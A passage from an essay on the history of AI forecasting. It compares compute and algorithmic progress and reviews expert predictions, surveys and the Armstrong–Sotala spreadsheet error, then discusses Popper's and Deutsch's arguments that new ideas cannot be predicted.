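Much of the later history supports him. The limits that Minsky and Papert proved for a single layer hold however fast the computer is. When AlexNet won in 2012, its competitors could have bought the same graphics processors, but they used specialised algorithms that they had refined for years. Methods also kept improving. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019.

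McCarthy's view that the computers of the 1970s were fast enough has held up much less well. They carried out about a million instructions per second. At that speed, 10¹⁵ operations would take 32 years, even if every instruction did useful arithmetic. In results reported by Gundlach and colleagues, a transformer trained with that many operations makes predictions of the next word or piece of a word that are about as uncertain as a choice among 200 equally likely options. A researcher in 1977 who knew the transformer's design could therefore have done almost nothing with it.

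### The case that AI lacked computing power

The roboticist Hans Moravec, a student of McCarthy's, made the case for computing power while the field still largely agreed with his teacher. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) calculated that the human visual system applies ten billion simple operations a second to the points of an image. The PDP-10, the usual computer in AI laboratories, was 1.6 million times slower. He compared AI with early aviation, in which designers struggled to perfect wings while their engines were too weak, and concluded that "with enough power anything will fly".

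McCarthy replied within three weeks. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he wrote that existing ideas might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He called Moravec's claim that researchers knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems "simply false". But he granted that the shortest path to AI might well include a millionfold increase in power.

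Moravec's later estimates start from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. In 1998, he estimated that the retina detects edges and motion at a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. Moravec took the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 trillion instructions a second. He then extrapolated the historical fall in the price of computing to estimate when such a machine would be cheap. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) recounts how his dates changed.

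| Time of forecast | Brain's operations per second | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked microprocessors in about ten years, with a budget like that of the Apollo programme | Nobody paid for it. |
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | A supercomputer in about 20 years, if AI received as much effort as weapons laboratories | Several supercomputers exceeded 10 trillion by the early 2000s, but researchers could not use them for robotics. |
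| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030 | Arrived by 2022 at the latest |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | A $1,000 computer before 2030 | Nearly reached in 2022 |

The last two outcomes are based on a graphics card that Nvidia launched in 2022 for about $1,600, or roughly $900 in 1998 money, not including the computer needed to run it. The card can perform up to about 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second, although real programs seldom reach that speed. Moravec's hardware forecasts were very good for predictions made 24 years or more in advance.

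His predicted dates did not depend much on the details of his brain estimate. By his figures, the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so scaling by neuron count instead of size would have made the estimate a hundred times lower. But when computing power doubles every one or two years, a hundredfold error shifts the date by only seven to thirteen years.

Moravec's assumption that intelligent machines would follow the hardware is less secure. In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers, for about $6 million, into a machine that exceeded 10 trillion operations a second, his 1980s estimate of the whole brain's computing power. Yet nobody was near human-level AI. Moravec could reply that such machines were busy with other work, and that by 1998 he had come to expect AI research to wait until that much power was cheaper. Even so, cheap hardware only gives researchers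 the chance to look for the right program, and his estimate from the retina doesn't help predict how long they will take to find it.

Moravec also underestimated how much compute learning would take. He expected factories to train robots on supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own computers. The largest training runs now use about 10²⁶ operations, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. A computer as fast as Moravec estimated the brain to be would need more than 30,000 years to perform that many, and his factory supercomputer would need more than 30 years. Either his estimate of the brain is much too low, or brains learn far more efficiently than present networks do.

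His best argument is that AI researchers lacked fast computers during the years of disappointment. Computers became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but individual AI programs still ran on machines of about 1 MIPS. Budgets shrank and the number of research groups grew, so laboratories bought cheaper computers instead of faster ones. The power available to AI programs then doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs that read text, recognised speech and drove vehicles began to work. If he is right, three decades of failure are weak evidence about the quality of the field's ideas, because hardly anyone had tried them on a fast computer. Chess was an exception. Computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines, and the programs improved steadily throughout.

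In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) draws a general rule from such cases. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first and satisfies them. Progress then levels off, and a simpler method that relies on search or learning overtakes the program once computing becomes cheap enough. Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, but the expert systems of the 1980s also fit the pattern.

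Sutton's rule, that general methods which exploit computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge, is easier to apply in hindsight. Genetic algorithms also replaced human knowledge with repeated search, and they were fashionable in the 1990s, but they did not become the basis of modern AI. Sutton writes that speech recognition advanced when massive computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use", so the advance also required someone to work out how to use the computation.

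### How much of the progress came from each?

Researchers measure progress in algorithms by how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same performance. A method that needs half as much provides the same gain as doubling the compute. Gains from algorithms and compute multiply, so comparing their logarithms is a fair way to divide the credit.

One recent estimate, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), uses the formula

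*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*.

*C* is a model's capability score, which combines its results on many tests, and *F* is the compute used to train it. *k* measures how much extra compute raises the score, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms. Comparing models that share a recipe but differ in size gives an estimate of *k*. Any rise in the best models' scores that extra compute doesn't explain counts as a rise in *b*. With *k* at 0.168 and *b* rising by 0.297 a year, the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

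The result depends heavily on *k*, which comes from only three families of Meta's LLaMA models. One family implies a yearly factor of 4 and another a factor of 20. The table compares this estimate with others. Its last column is based on the assumption that training compute grows fivefold a year.

| Source | Yearly fall in the compute needed | Algorithms' share of progress |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 times | 30% to 53% |
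| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times (range 1 to 50) | 53% (range 0% to 71%) |
| Epoch AI | 10 times (range 2 to 50) | 59% (range 30% to 71%) |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 times | 63% to 72% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | 32% |

The third row is a best guess from *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier model's performance falls. The central estimates suggest that algorithms and compute both contributed a lot, but the ranges are too wide to show which contributed more.

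Much of the progress these studies credit to algorithms may also have come from better data. Beren Millidge argues this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), though he says he has no very detailed evidence. Epoch AI finds this plausible and cites DistilBERT, a small language model trained on the outputs of a larger one, which kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. Epoch AI also notes that if algorithms had become ten times more efficient each year, DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model, would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. The two designs do not look different enough to explain such a gain.

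### Ideas that pay off only at scale

Gundlach and colleagues offer another explanation. They took a small modern transformer and replaced its components one at a time with older versions. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. They then trained transformers and LSTMs of various sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

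When these curves are extended to the budgets of 2023, the estimated gain from the change from LSTMs to early transformers is a factor of 352. A change in how developers divide compute between a larger network and more training text contributes a further factor of 3.7, and all other improvements together contribute a factor of 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. The two ideas, the transformer and the new division of compute, account for 88 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

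It is hard to say whether the gain came from ideas or from compute, because a developer with a small budget would have gained little from the transformer, and one with a large budget would have wasted most of the money without it. The measured rate of progress also depends on which model is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same improved design. The efficiency of these models appears to grow by about 63 per cent a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with ordinary transformers.

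These numbers are uncertain. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, so the estimates for recent compute budgets extrapolate the curves by a factor of at least 100,000. The researchers say that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. Epoch AI adds that AI improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by ideas that depend on scale.

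By a rough estimate, developers without the ideas behind the factor of 3,360 would have needed at least 3,360 times as much compute to match the best models of 2023. Compute budgets were growing about 4.1-fold a year, so reaching that level would have taken about six years, if anyone had been willing to pay for it. By comparison, 26 years passed between the *Nature* paper and AlexNet. Researchers had several good ideas in those years, including convolutional networks, so slow computers and scarce data were not the only causes of the delay. But from 1986 onwards, compute and data were probably the larger obstacle. Before then, nearly everyone in AI lacked back-propagation, although Werbos had already written it down.

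Growing compute also helps researchers recognise good ideas. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a valuable method may look modest in a small experiment, and that some methods might even do worse than their rivals until somebody runs them at large scale. A University of Chicago team likewise found, in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, that the largest past advances took a great deal of compute to develop and validate. Forethought gives the example of a discovery that saves a factor of 3 today but would save a factor of 100 with the budgets of a few years later. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM by so much that its inventor would almost certainly notice.

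A forecaster who thinks AI needs another idea therefore has to consider that the idea may already be in print, with results too weak to attract attention. For 38 years after Werbos's thesis, the necessary training method existed, but nobody could have shown that it was the one AI needed.

A forecast can be nearly right even if it doesn't anticipate a new idea. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that a straight line drawn through the best models' capability scores in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress, because developers began to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The line came close because models already had a record of steady improvement on a measure that covered many tasks, which neural networks did not have in 1986.

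## How accurate have AI predictions been when they are counted?

Many forecasts of human-level AI have had no such record to support them. Armstrong and Sotala found in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) that a surprisingly large number of forecasters neither broke the problem into parts nor built a model they could check against data, and that some openly relied on their feelings.

For the study, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Because the forecasters had phrased their dates in many ways, Armstrong converted each one to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range and the median answer of a survey, counting each survey as one prediction. If a forecaster gave a date only for superintelligent AI, or for something short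 of the human level, he used that date unchanged.

These rules could introduce errors. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, later edited the collection down to 65 predictions. In its notes, titled *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the project points out that predictions of AI "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same thing, but Armstrong's method could date the two predictions fifty years apart.

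The experts' predictions often differed by fifty years. If one expert predicts AI in 2020 and another in 2070, at least one of them will be off by 25 years or more, no matter when AI arrives.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested two popular theories about AI forecasts. One, the Maes-Garreau law, is that people expect AI to arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those fell within five years of it. AI Impacts likewise found almost no correlation between forecasters' ages and how long they expected AI to take.

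The other theory is that AI is always 15 to 25 years away. A forecaster who names such a date can claim to be doing relevant work with little risk of being proved wrong during his career. The predictions fit this theory better. Of the 62 that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts, 21 (34 per cent) lay 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 (39 per cent) that they attributed to non-experts. The two groups' predictions were so similar that Armstrong and Sotala saw no sign that expertise added anything.

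### The spreadsheet error

Armstrong and Sotala had not actually compared experts with non-experts. Grace explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that their published data had no column separating the two groups. One column recorded how each forecaster had reached a date, with eight possible entries such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". Exactly 62 predictions were marked "expert authority", the same as the reported number of experts. Sotala suggested that he and Armstrong must have misread this column, and both agreed that the finding rested on an error.

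"Expert authority" seems to have meant either that an expert gave no reason beyond intuition or that a non-expert relied on experts. AI researchers who argued from a model, such as Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel, therefore counted as non-experts, while Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the *Life* article about Shakey, counted as an expert. Five people, including Good and Moravec, appeared in both groups.

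Armstrong then counted the predictions again, this time in four groups. "AGI researchers" here are people who work directly on general intelligence, and "AI researchers" are the rest of the field.

| Group | Predictions 10 to 25 years ahead | Predictions more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
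| All | 36% | 22% |

The percentages are consistent with groups of only 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, so one more AGI researcher with a different opinion could move that group's figure by several points. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". Even so, among predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts found a median date of 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers.

Armstrong still saw a preference for dates 10 to 25 years ahead in every group except the "others". Among AI researchers the preference is slight. Of all their predictions, 27 per cent fell in that range, and an even spread of their predictions for the next 75 years would have put about 15 per cent there. In a group of 22, the difference is two or three predictions.

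The original claim is still repeated after its correction. Breezyscroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*, a news article about a later survey, cites the 2012 study as evidence that experts' predictions were no more accurate than the public's. By their own account, Armstrong and Sotala did not measure accuracy. They compared how far in the future people's predicted dates were, and most of those dates had not yet arrived.

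Their advice to attach much more uncertainty to any single date rests on the disagreement among forecasters and on research on expert judgement, not on the misread column. That research shows that people judge best when they soon learn whether they were right, which someone predicting human-level AI in thirty years cannot do.

### Do failed predictions resemble new ones?

Fifteen of the predictions had failed by 2012. Their time horizons were similar to those in the whole collection, so Armstrong and Sotala inferred that recent forecasters were probably making the same mistakes as their predecessors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* argues that this inference is wrong, because predictions with short horizons fail first.

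Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 equal numbers of people predicted AI in ten, twenty and thirty years. By the end of 2010, all the predictions from 1980 have failed, along with the ten- and twenty-year predictions from 1990 and the ten-year predictions from 2000. Ten-year predictions make up half of the failures but only a third of all predictions. If forecasters keep making the same mix of short and long predictions, the failed ones should therefore tend to have shorter time spans than the collection as a whole. In Armstrong and Sotala's data they did not, which suggests that later forecasters made fewer long predictions than earlier ones.

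AI Impacts also found that predictions made before and after 2000 gave waits of about the same length. But six public statements from before 1980 all gave waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2 per cent of the time. These statements fit the common view that early researchers were wildly optimistic, but a survey from the same period does not.

### The 1972 survey

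In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near artificial intelligence estimated when a computer would show adult human-level intelligence. Donald Michie of Edinburgh published the results in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973). He wrote that such forecasts had no objective basis and that one could only record samples of opinion. Muehlhauser gives the answers as percentages, which add up to 101 because of rounding.

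| Expected wait from 1972 | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| More than 50 years | 42% |

The fifty years ended in 2022, so more than half of the respondents expected human-level AI too early. The largest group may still prove right.

Michie said little about how the survey was done, and AI Impacts could not tell whether he had run it himself. The survey also seems to have offered only five answers, with nothing between twenty and fifty years, so somebody who expected AI in 35 years had to round up or down. The median answer of fifty years is therefore only approximate.

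In *Michie and overoptimism*, Grace (2015) counts 63 respondents to the survey. Wang and Potter's collection recorded them all as a single prediction and entered it twice. The second entry came from *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973), which mentioned the survey and itself described machines as "still remote" from human-level thought. Apart from the survey, the collection had only eleven predictions from before 1980, according to Grace.

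The share of early forecasts that were optimistic depends heavily on whether the survey counts as one prediction or many. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all eleven of the other forecasters expected AI within twenty years. If the survey counts as one prediction of fifty years, 11 of 12 early forecasts, or 92 per cent, were that optimistic. If each respondent counts separately, the figure is 28 of 74, or 38 per cent.

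AI Impacts removed survey results from its edited collection because it considers them too different from public statements to count the two together. That is reasonable, but it means the early record includes only the few people who chose to publish a date. The 63 survey answers are much better evidence of what computer scientists in general believed in 1972.

### Why the record leans towards optimism

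People who expect rapid progress in AI are more likely to work in the field, and people who work in it make most of the forecasts that others take seriously. In *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), AI Impacts guesses that drawing forecasters from optimistic groups moves the median predicted date about two decades earlier, and that relying on voluntary statements instead of surveys moves it by less than a decade.

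Some evidence supports the second guess. AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar groups of people. In three comparisons the survey's median date was 7 to 23 years later, and in the other four it was about the same.

A collector is also more likely to record a claim that AI will arrive by a certain date than a claim that it will not. The second kind of claim gives no arrival date to plot on a graph. Ray Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation. The collection counted Kurzweil's side as a prediction but left out Kapor's, according to AI Impacts (2015).

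Many of the forecasters also belonged to the same social circles. Muehlhauser sorted the 65 predictions in the edited collection into four categories:

- 5 came from the earliest AI scientists, before 1971.
- 18 came from a close group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s or corresponded with people who did.
- 23 came from interviews that the transhumanist Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012.
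- 29 came from other people.

These numbers add up to 75, but the "29" is probably a slip for 19, which would make the total 65. Muehlhauser also writes that the first three categories make up about 70 per cent of the predictions, and 46 is 71 per cent of 65. Either way, most of the predictions came from three sources.

MIRI commissioned the collection. It had also created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews, and one of the futurists had co-founded MIRI. Muehlhauser suspects that people with contacts in machine learning might have found quite different forecasts had they done the search, and he advises against drawing strong conclusions from any pattern in the collection.

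### Surveys since 2012

Surveys collect predictions from people who would never have published one. In a survey reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), the median respondent gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences and journals. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports that these surveys grew from 352 respondents in 2016 to 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The 2023 respondents gave an even chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, while the 2022 date had been 2060. The expected wait fell from 38 years to 24 in about a year, during which ChatGPT came out. Either the researchers had learned a great deal in that year, or many of them had not thought hard about the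 question before. The 2024 survey had 1,580 respondents, and its title includes the words "sooner than we thought".

The wording of a survey question affects the answers even more than the year of the survey. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better than people, and when they would be able to do every occupation. The date for an even chance was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years, even though an occupation consists of tasks and machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the selection of optimistic respondents. Neither date deserves much confidence until researchers answer such closely related questions consistently.

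*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a newer project, in which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys computer scientists, economists and other specialists every month, using more specific questions and repeating them more often. The panel's members disagree widely. In 2025 a quarter of them gave AI an 81 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30 per cent. In 2026 the institute said that recent results on benchmarks, standard tests of AI systems, suggested that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

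### Forecasts that have come due

Many forecasts of smaller steps in AI have reached their dates, though it is too early to grade a prediction for 2047. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts into one. By June 2023, 69 had clear answers. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found no overall tendency to expect too much or too little. The forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers, and these errors roughly cancelled out.

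About 70 per cent of the forecasts were better than a guess spread evenly over the possible range, though the average score was well below the site's usual standard. Forecasts about two years ahead were no worse than those for the next few months. Prieto also doubts that all the questions measured AI progress. Questions about computing power, for example, mostly concerned supercomputers that run scientific simulations, and some of these had none of the graphics processors that AI developers use.

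Another group tried to predict, about a year ahead, the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the answers of 421 people, most of whom had found the survey through a newsletter or social media. The respondents were unusually confident about rapid progress, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Many of the questions reflected a view of the future like that of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and their abilities then grow very quickly.

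| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | about right |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% | about right |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% | too high |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% | too low |
| Cybench, computer-security competitions | 62% | 82% | too low |
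| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | too low |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% | too high |

Flaws in SWE-bench Verified may partly explain the missed prediction. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that at least 59 per cent of the 138 hard problems it checked had tests that rejected correct answers. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so even a very capable system would have had trouble scoring much above 84 per cent honestly.

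The revenue forecast started from an outdated figure of $4.7 billion. A forecaster who started from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion and expected revenue to triple would have predicted $19.2 billion. That would still have been far too low, because revenue grew almost fivefold. People who were more optimistic about AI than nearly anyone else underestimated how much customers would pay for it. They also expected more than three times as much public concern about technology as there was.

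Respondents who expected machines to surpass people by 2030 predicted the benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected it later, so the results don't show which group is right about human-level AI. Two forecasters can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still differ by decades about when human-level AI will arrive, because one of them thinks the tests leave out much of what real work requires. Epoch AI sees this kind of disagreement between Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that human-level AI is several decades away.

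Predictions that people volunteer in public have tended to err the other way. The annual online review *2025 in AI predictions* concludes that most of the 2025 predictions it evaluated overestimated advances in AI's capabilities. Its author chose them for convenience and admits that people who make notable short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive results. The contrast with the Metaculus tournament would be expected if bold claims attract attention, because a website where everyone answers the same question also includes forecasts from people who expect nothing remarkable.

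These results give little support for a general correction, such as adding ten years to every AI forecast. That might make bold public predictions more accurate, but it would make the median forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld less accurate.

### "AI is always twenty years away"

The saying has some truth as a description of public statements. In Armstrong's recount, 36 per cent of the predictions lay 10 to 25 years ahead. The correlation between the year of a prediction and the predicted wait was only 0.13, so later forecasters predicted waits about as long as earlier ones had. But most of the predictions were made within a twenty-year period, which is too short to show what people "always" say.

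Survey results fit poorly with the saying that AI is always twenty years away. The median predicted wait was about fifty years in 1972, 38 years in 2022 and 24 years in 2023. The questions differed, so small changes mean little, but these changes are large. In the ten surveys that AI Impacts had found from 2005 onwards, medians of twenty to forty years were common. Researchers as a group came close to predicting twenty years only recently, after rapid progress, and the old saying about their predecessors is not evidence that they are wrong.

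Even if forecasters had named the same wait in every decade, they might not have been ignoring the evidence. A player who needs a six should expect to throw the die six more times, on average, however many times he has already failed. Similarly, a researcher who thinks a missing insight is equally likely to turn up in any year could say "about twenty years" in 1970, 1990 and 2010 without contradicting herself. The repeated answer would not show whether she had good grounds for choosing twenty years.

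## Can anyone predict an idea that nobody has had yet?

An argument by the philosopher Karl Popper seems to imply that she could have no good grounds for any number. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as a book in 1957, Popper attacked theories based on supposed laws of history, such as Karl Marx's theory that capitalism must give way to socialism. McDonough (2021) sets out Popper's reasoning in five steps in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*.

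1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore no theory of history can work as theoretical physics does.
5. Therefore the search for laws of history is misguided.

The first two steps are the premises, which McDonough illustrates with Thomas Malthus. Malthus predicted mass starvation because population was growing and resources were finite, but he could not have known what later generations would learn about producing food.

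Popper thought the second premise convincing in itself, since nobody can anticipate today what people will know only tomorrow. He also published a formal proof in 1982. According to the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?*, the proof is meant to show that no scientist or calculating machine can use scientific methods to predict its own future results. Roughly, the argument is that a machine that worked out tomorrow's result today would already have that result.

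In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre repeats a story he credits to Popper. Two people are talking in the Old Stone Age, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes and a hub, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it.

1. To predict an invention, a forecaster must say what it is.
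2. To say what a radically new invention is, he must already have worked out the idea, which amounts to inventing it.
3. Therefore nobody can predict a radically new invention.

The physicist David Deutsch extended the argument to probabilities in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He accepts a prediction only if it follows from a good explanation of how something works. An astronomer can predict an eclipse because she can explain how the earth and moon move. Somebody in 1900 would have needed discoveries that nobody had made to explain how the twentieth century would go. Deutsch points out that people in 1900 had never thought of nuclear power or the internet, so they did not even consider them unlikely. He concludes that nobody can predict an outcome, or even its probability, when new knowledge will significantly affect it.

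### McCarthy's five to 500 years

McCarthy reasoned about AI in a similar way. Muehlhauser quotes his estimate of five to 500 years along with the request for 1.7 Einsteins. McCarthy had made that estimate by 1972, when he thought that a single stroke of genius might leave only a few years of work, but that many discoveries might have to come one after another. The range was wide because he did not know how many ideas were missing.

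McCarthy still gave the same range thirty years later. In *From here to human-level AI*, McCarthy (2007) repeated that nobody could reliably predict a date, but added that he was inclined to bet on the twenty-first century. He therefore thought that some judgements about when the missing ideas would arrive had some value, even though nobody knew what those ideas were.

Mark Humphrys, a computer scientist, also believed that AI needed a long series of conceptual breakthroughs. He compared the field to physics before Newton and thought it might have another one or two hundred years to go. But nobody before Newton could have predicted when his insights would come, and the lack of breakthroughs in AI is likewise a reason to doubt any date, including a late one.

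### Predicting a date without the idea

MacIntyre's Stone Age forecaster could instead have predicted, without knowing what a wheel was, that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy stones within ten years. People often describe what an invention will do long before anyone knows how to make it. In 1878 the cartoonist George du Maurier drew a couple in London talking to their daughter in Ceylon through a screen above the mantelpiece, 47 years before John Logie Baird first demonstrated television in public.

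McCarthy could describe some of AI's missing abilities in the same way. An earlier version of his 2007 paper, *From Here to Human-Level AI*, discusses an exam question about finding a building's height with a barometer. The expected answer is to compare the air pressure at the top and bottom, but a student could also drop the barometer from the roof and time its fall, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for being told the height. No programmer could list in advance every fact that might matter in marking such answers, so McCarthy concluded that a human-level program must decide for itself what is relevant. He could state this requirement without knowing how to meet it, and he expected meeting it to be difficult.

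Human-level AI is also defined by what it can do, so MacIntyre's argument does not rule out predicting it. Deutsch's objection is harder to answer. A life insurer can estimate how many customers will die next year because it has records of many similar people, but nobody has records of many similar worlds that lacked the same idea about AI.

If a probability must come from a scientific explanation, Deutsch is right that nobody has a probability here. But people also use probabilities to express how confident they are. A government that decides whether to prepare for human-level AI acts on some view of how likely it is, even if no official writes down a number. In a 2012 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, Deutsch himself called it plausible that researchers were only one idea away from human-level AI, though it would have to be one of the best ideas ever. Anyone who finds that plausible can't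 also be very confident that human-level AI is a century off.

We can also sometimes predict the overall growth of knowledge without predicting its details. Moravec's 1998 forecast of cheap computing power was nearly right 24 years later, although it depended on manufacturing techniques that nobody had yet invented. He did not need to know what they would be, because the work of many engineers averages out. Such a trend can still be useful for prediction, though we should be less confident in it because, as Popper could reply, a trend is not a law and may stop at any time.

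### How much a wide range rules out

The chance of an early date depends on how we spread probability over McCarthy's range of 5 to 500 years. The table shows two ways to do this. The first treats every year as equally likely. The second treats every doubling of the wait as equally likely, so the idea is as likely to arrive in 5 to 10 years as in 50 to 100.

| Wait | Every year equally likely | Every doubling equally likely |
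|---|---|---|
| 10 years or less | 1% | 15% |
| 50 years or less | 9% | 50% |
| 93 years or less (2007 to the end of the century) | 18% | 63% |
| More than 100 years | 81% | 35% |

The first method is less neutral than it looks, because it makes a forecaster who claims ignorance 99 per cent sure that nothing will happen in the first ten years. McCarthy's inclination to bet on the twenty-first century fits the second method much better. A forecaster who uses the second method should not promise human-level AI within ten years, since the chance is only 15 per cent, or promise that it is more than a century away, since she would be wrong almost two times in three.

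McCarthy was more confident about which methods would fail. In slides from 2004, he asked whether computers a thousand times faster, more facts of the same kind in Cyc, or bigger neural networks would lead to human-level AI, and answered "No". This was also a prediction about future knowledge, because nobody had yet built networks close to today's size and seen what they could do. Networks have since become much larger and better designed, so their progress does not prove that size alone was enough. But his argument about unknown ideas gave him no more reason to firmly rule out these methods than to set a firm date for human-level AI.

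### Ideas that several people had at once

Some discoveries seem to come when the groundwork for them is ready. Newton and Gottfried Leibniz independently invented calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace independently arrived at natural selection. In computing, McCarthy mentions that Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each independently thought of measuring an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that generates it. All three published in the 1960s, when computers and their theory were still fairly new. In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such discoveries and inventions and asked whether inventions were inevitable.

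If simultaneous discoveries happen because the groundwork is ready, a forecaster could watch for that groundwork without knowing the idea itself. But chance could also produce many of these discoveries. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded men who each reach for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. On average, 368 apples are picked by nobody, 368 by one man and 264 by two or more. More than one man therefore reaches for about 42 per cent of the apples that anyone picks, even though all the apples are equally ripe. Many simultaneous discoveries may likewise show only that many people were looking.

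Lists of this kind also leave out ideas that came long after the groundwork was ready, because it is hard to tell when they first became possible. Gregor Mendel's rules of heredity fit both patterns. He published them in 1866, but few biologists took notice. In 1900, Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns each reported the same rules within weeks of each other.

The philosopher Herbert Marcuse raised a related objection to Popper in *Notes on the Problem of Historical Laws* (1959). He thought that new knowledge changes history only once people accept it, and that acceptance depends on a society's needs and abilities. The long neglect of back-propagation partly supports him. A forecaster might therefore get some indication of whether a field would adopt a new idea by watching whether it has the money, machines and interest to use one, but she still would not know whether the idea existed.

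### Rutherford and Szilard

In 1932 two physicists at Ernest Rutherford's laboratory in Cambridge split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released far more energy than the proton carried, but so few protons hit a nucleus that the apparatus used much more energy than it produced. In September 1933 Rutherford told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked to such reactions for power was talking "moonshine".

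Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in a newspaper. He later recalled thinking of a chain reaction while waiting to cross a street. If a nucleus that absorbed one neutron released two, each of those could strike another nucleus, and the number would keep doubling. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron only the year before. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them as they repel protons.

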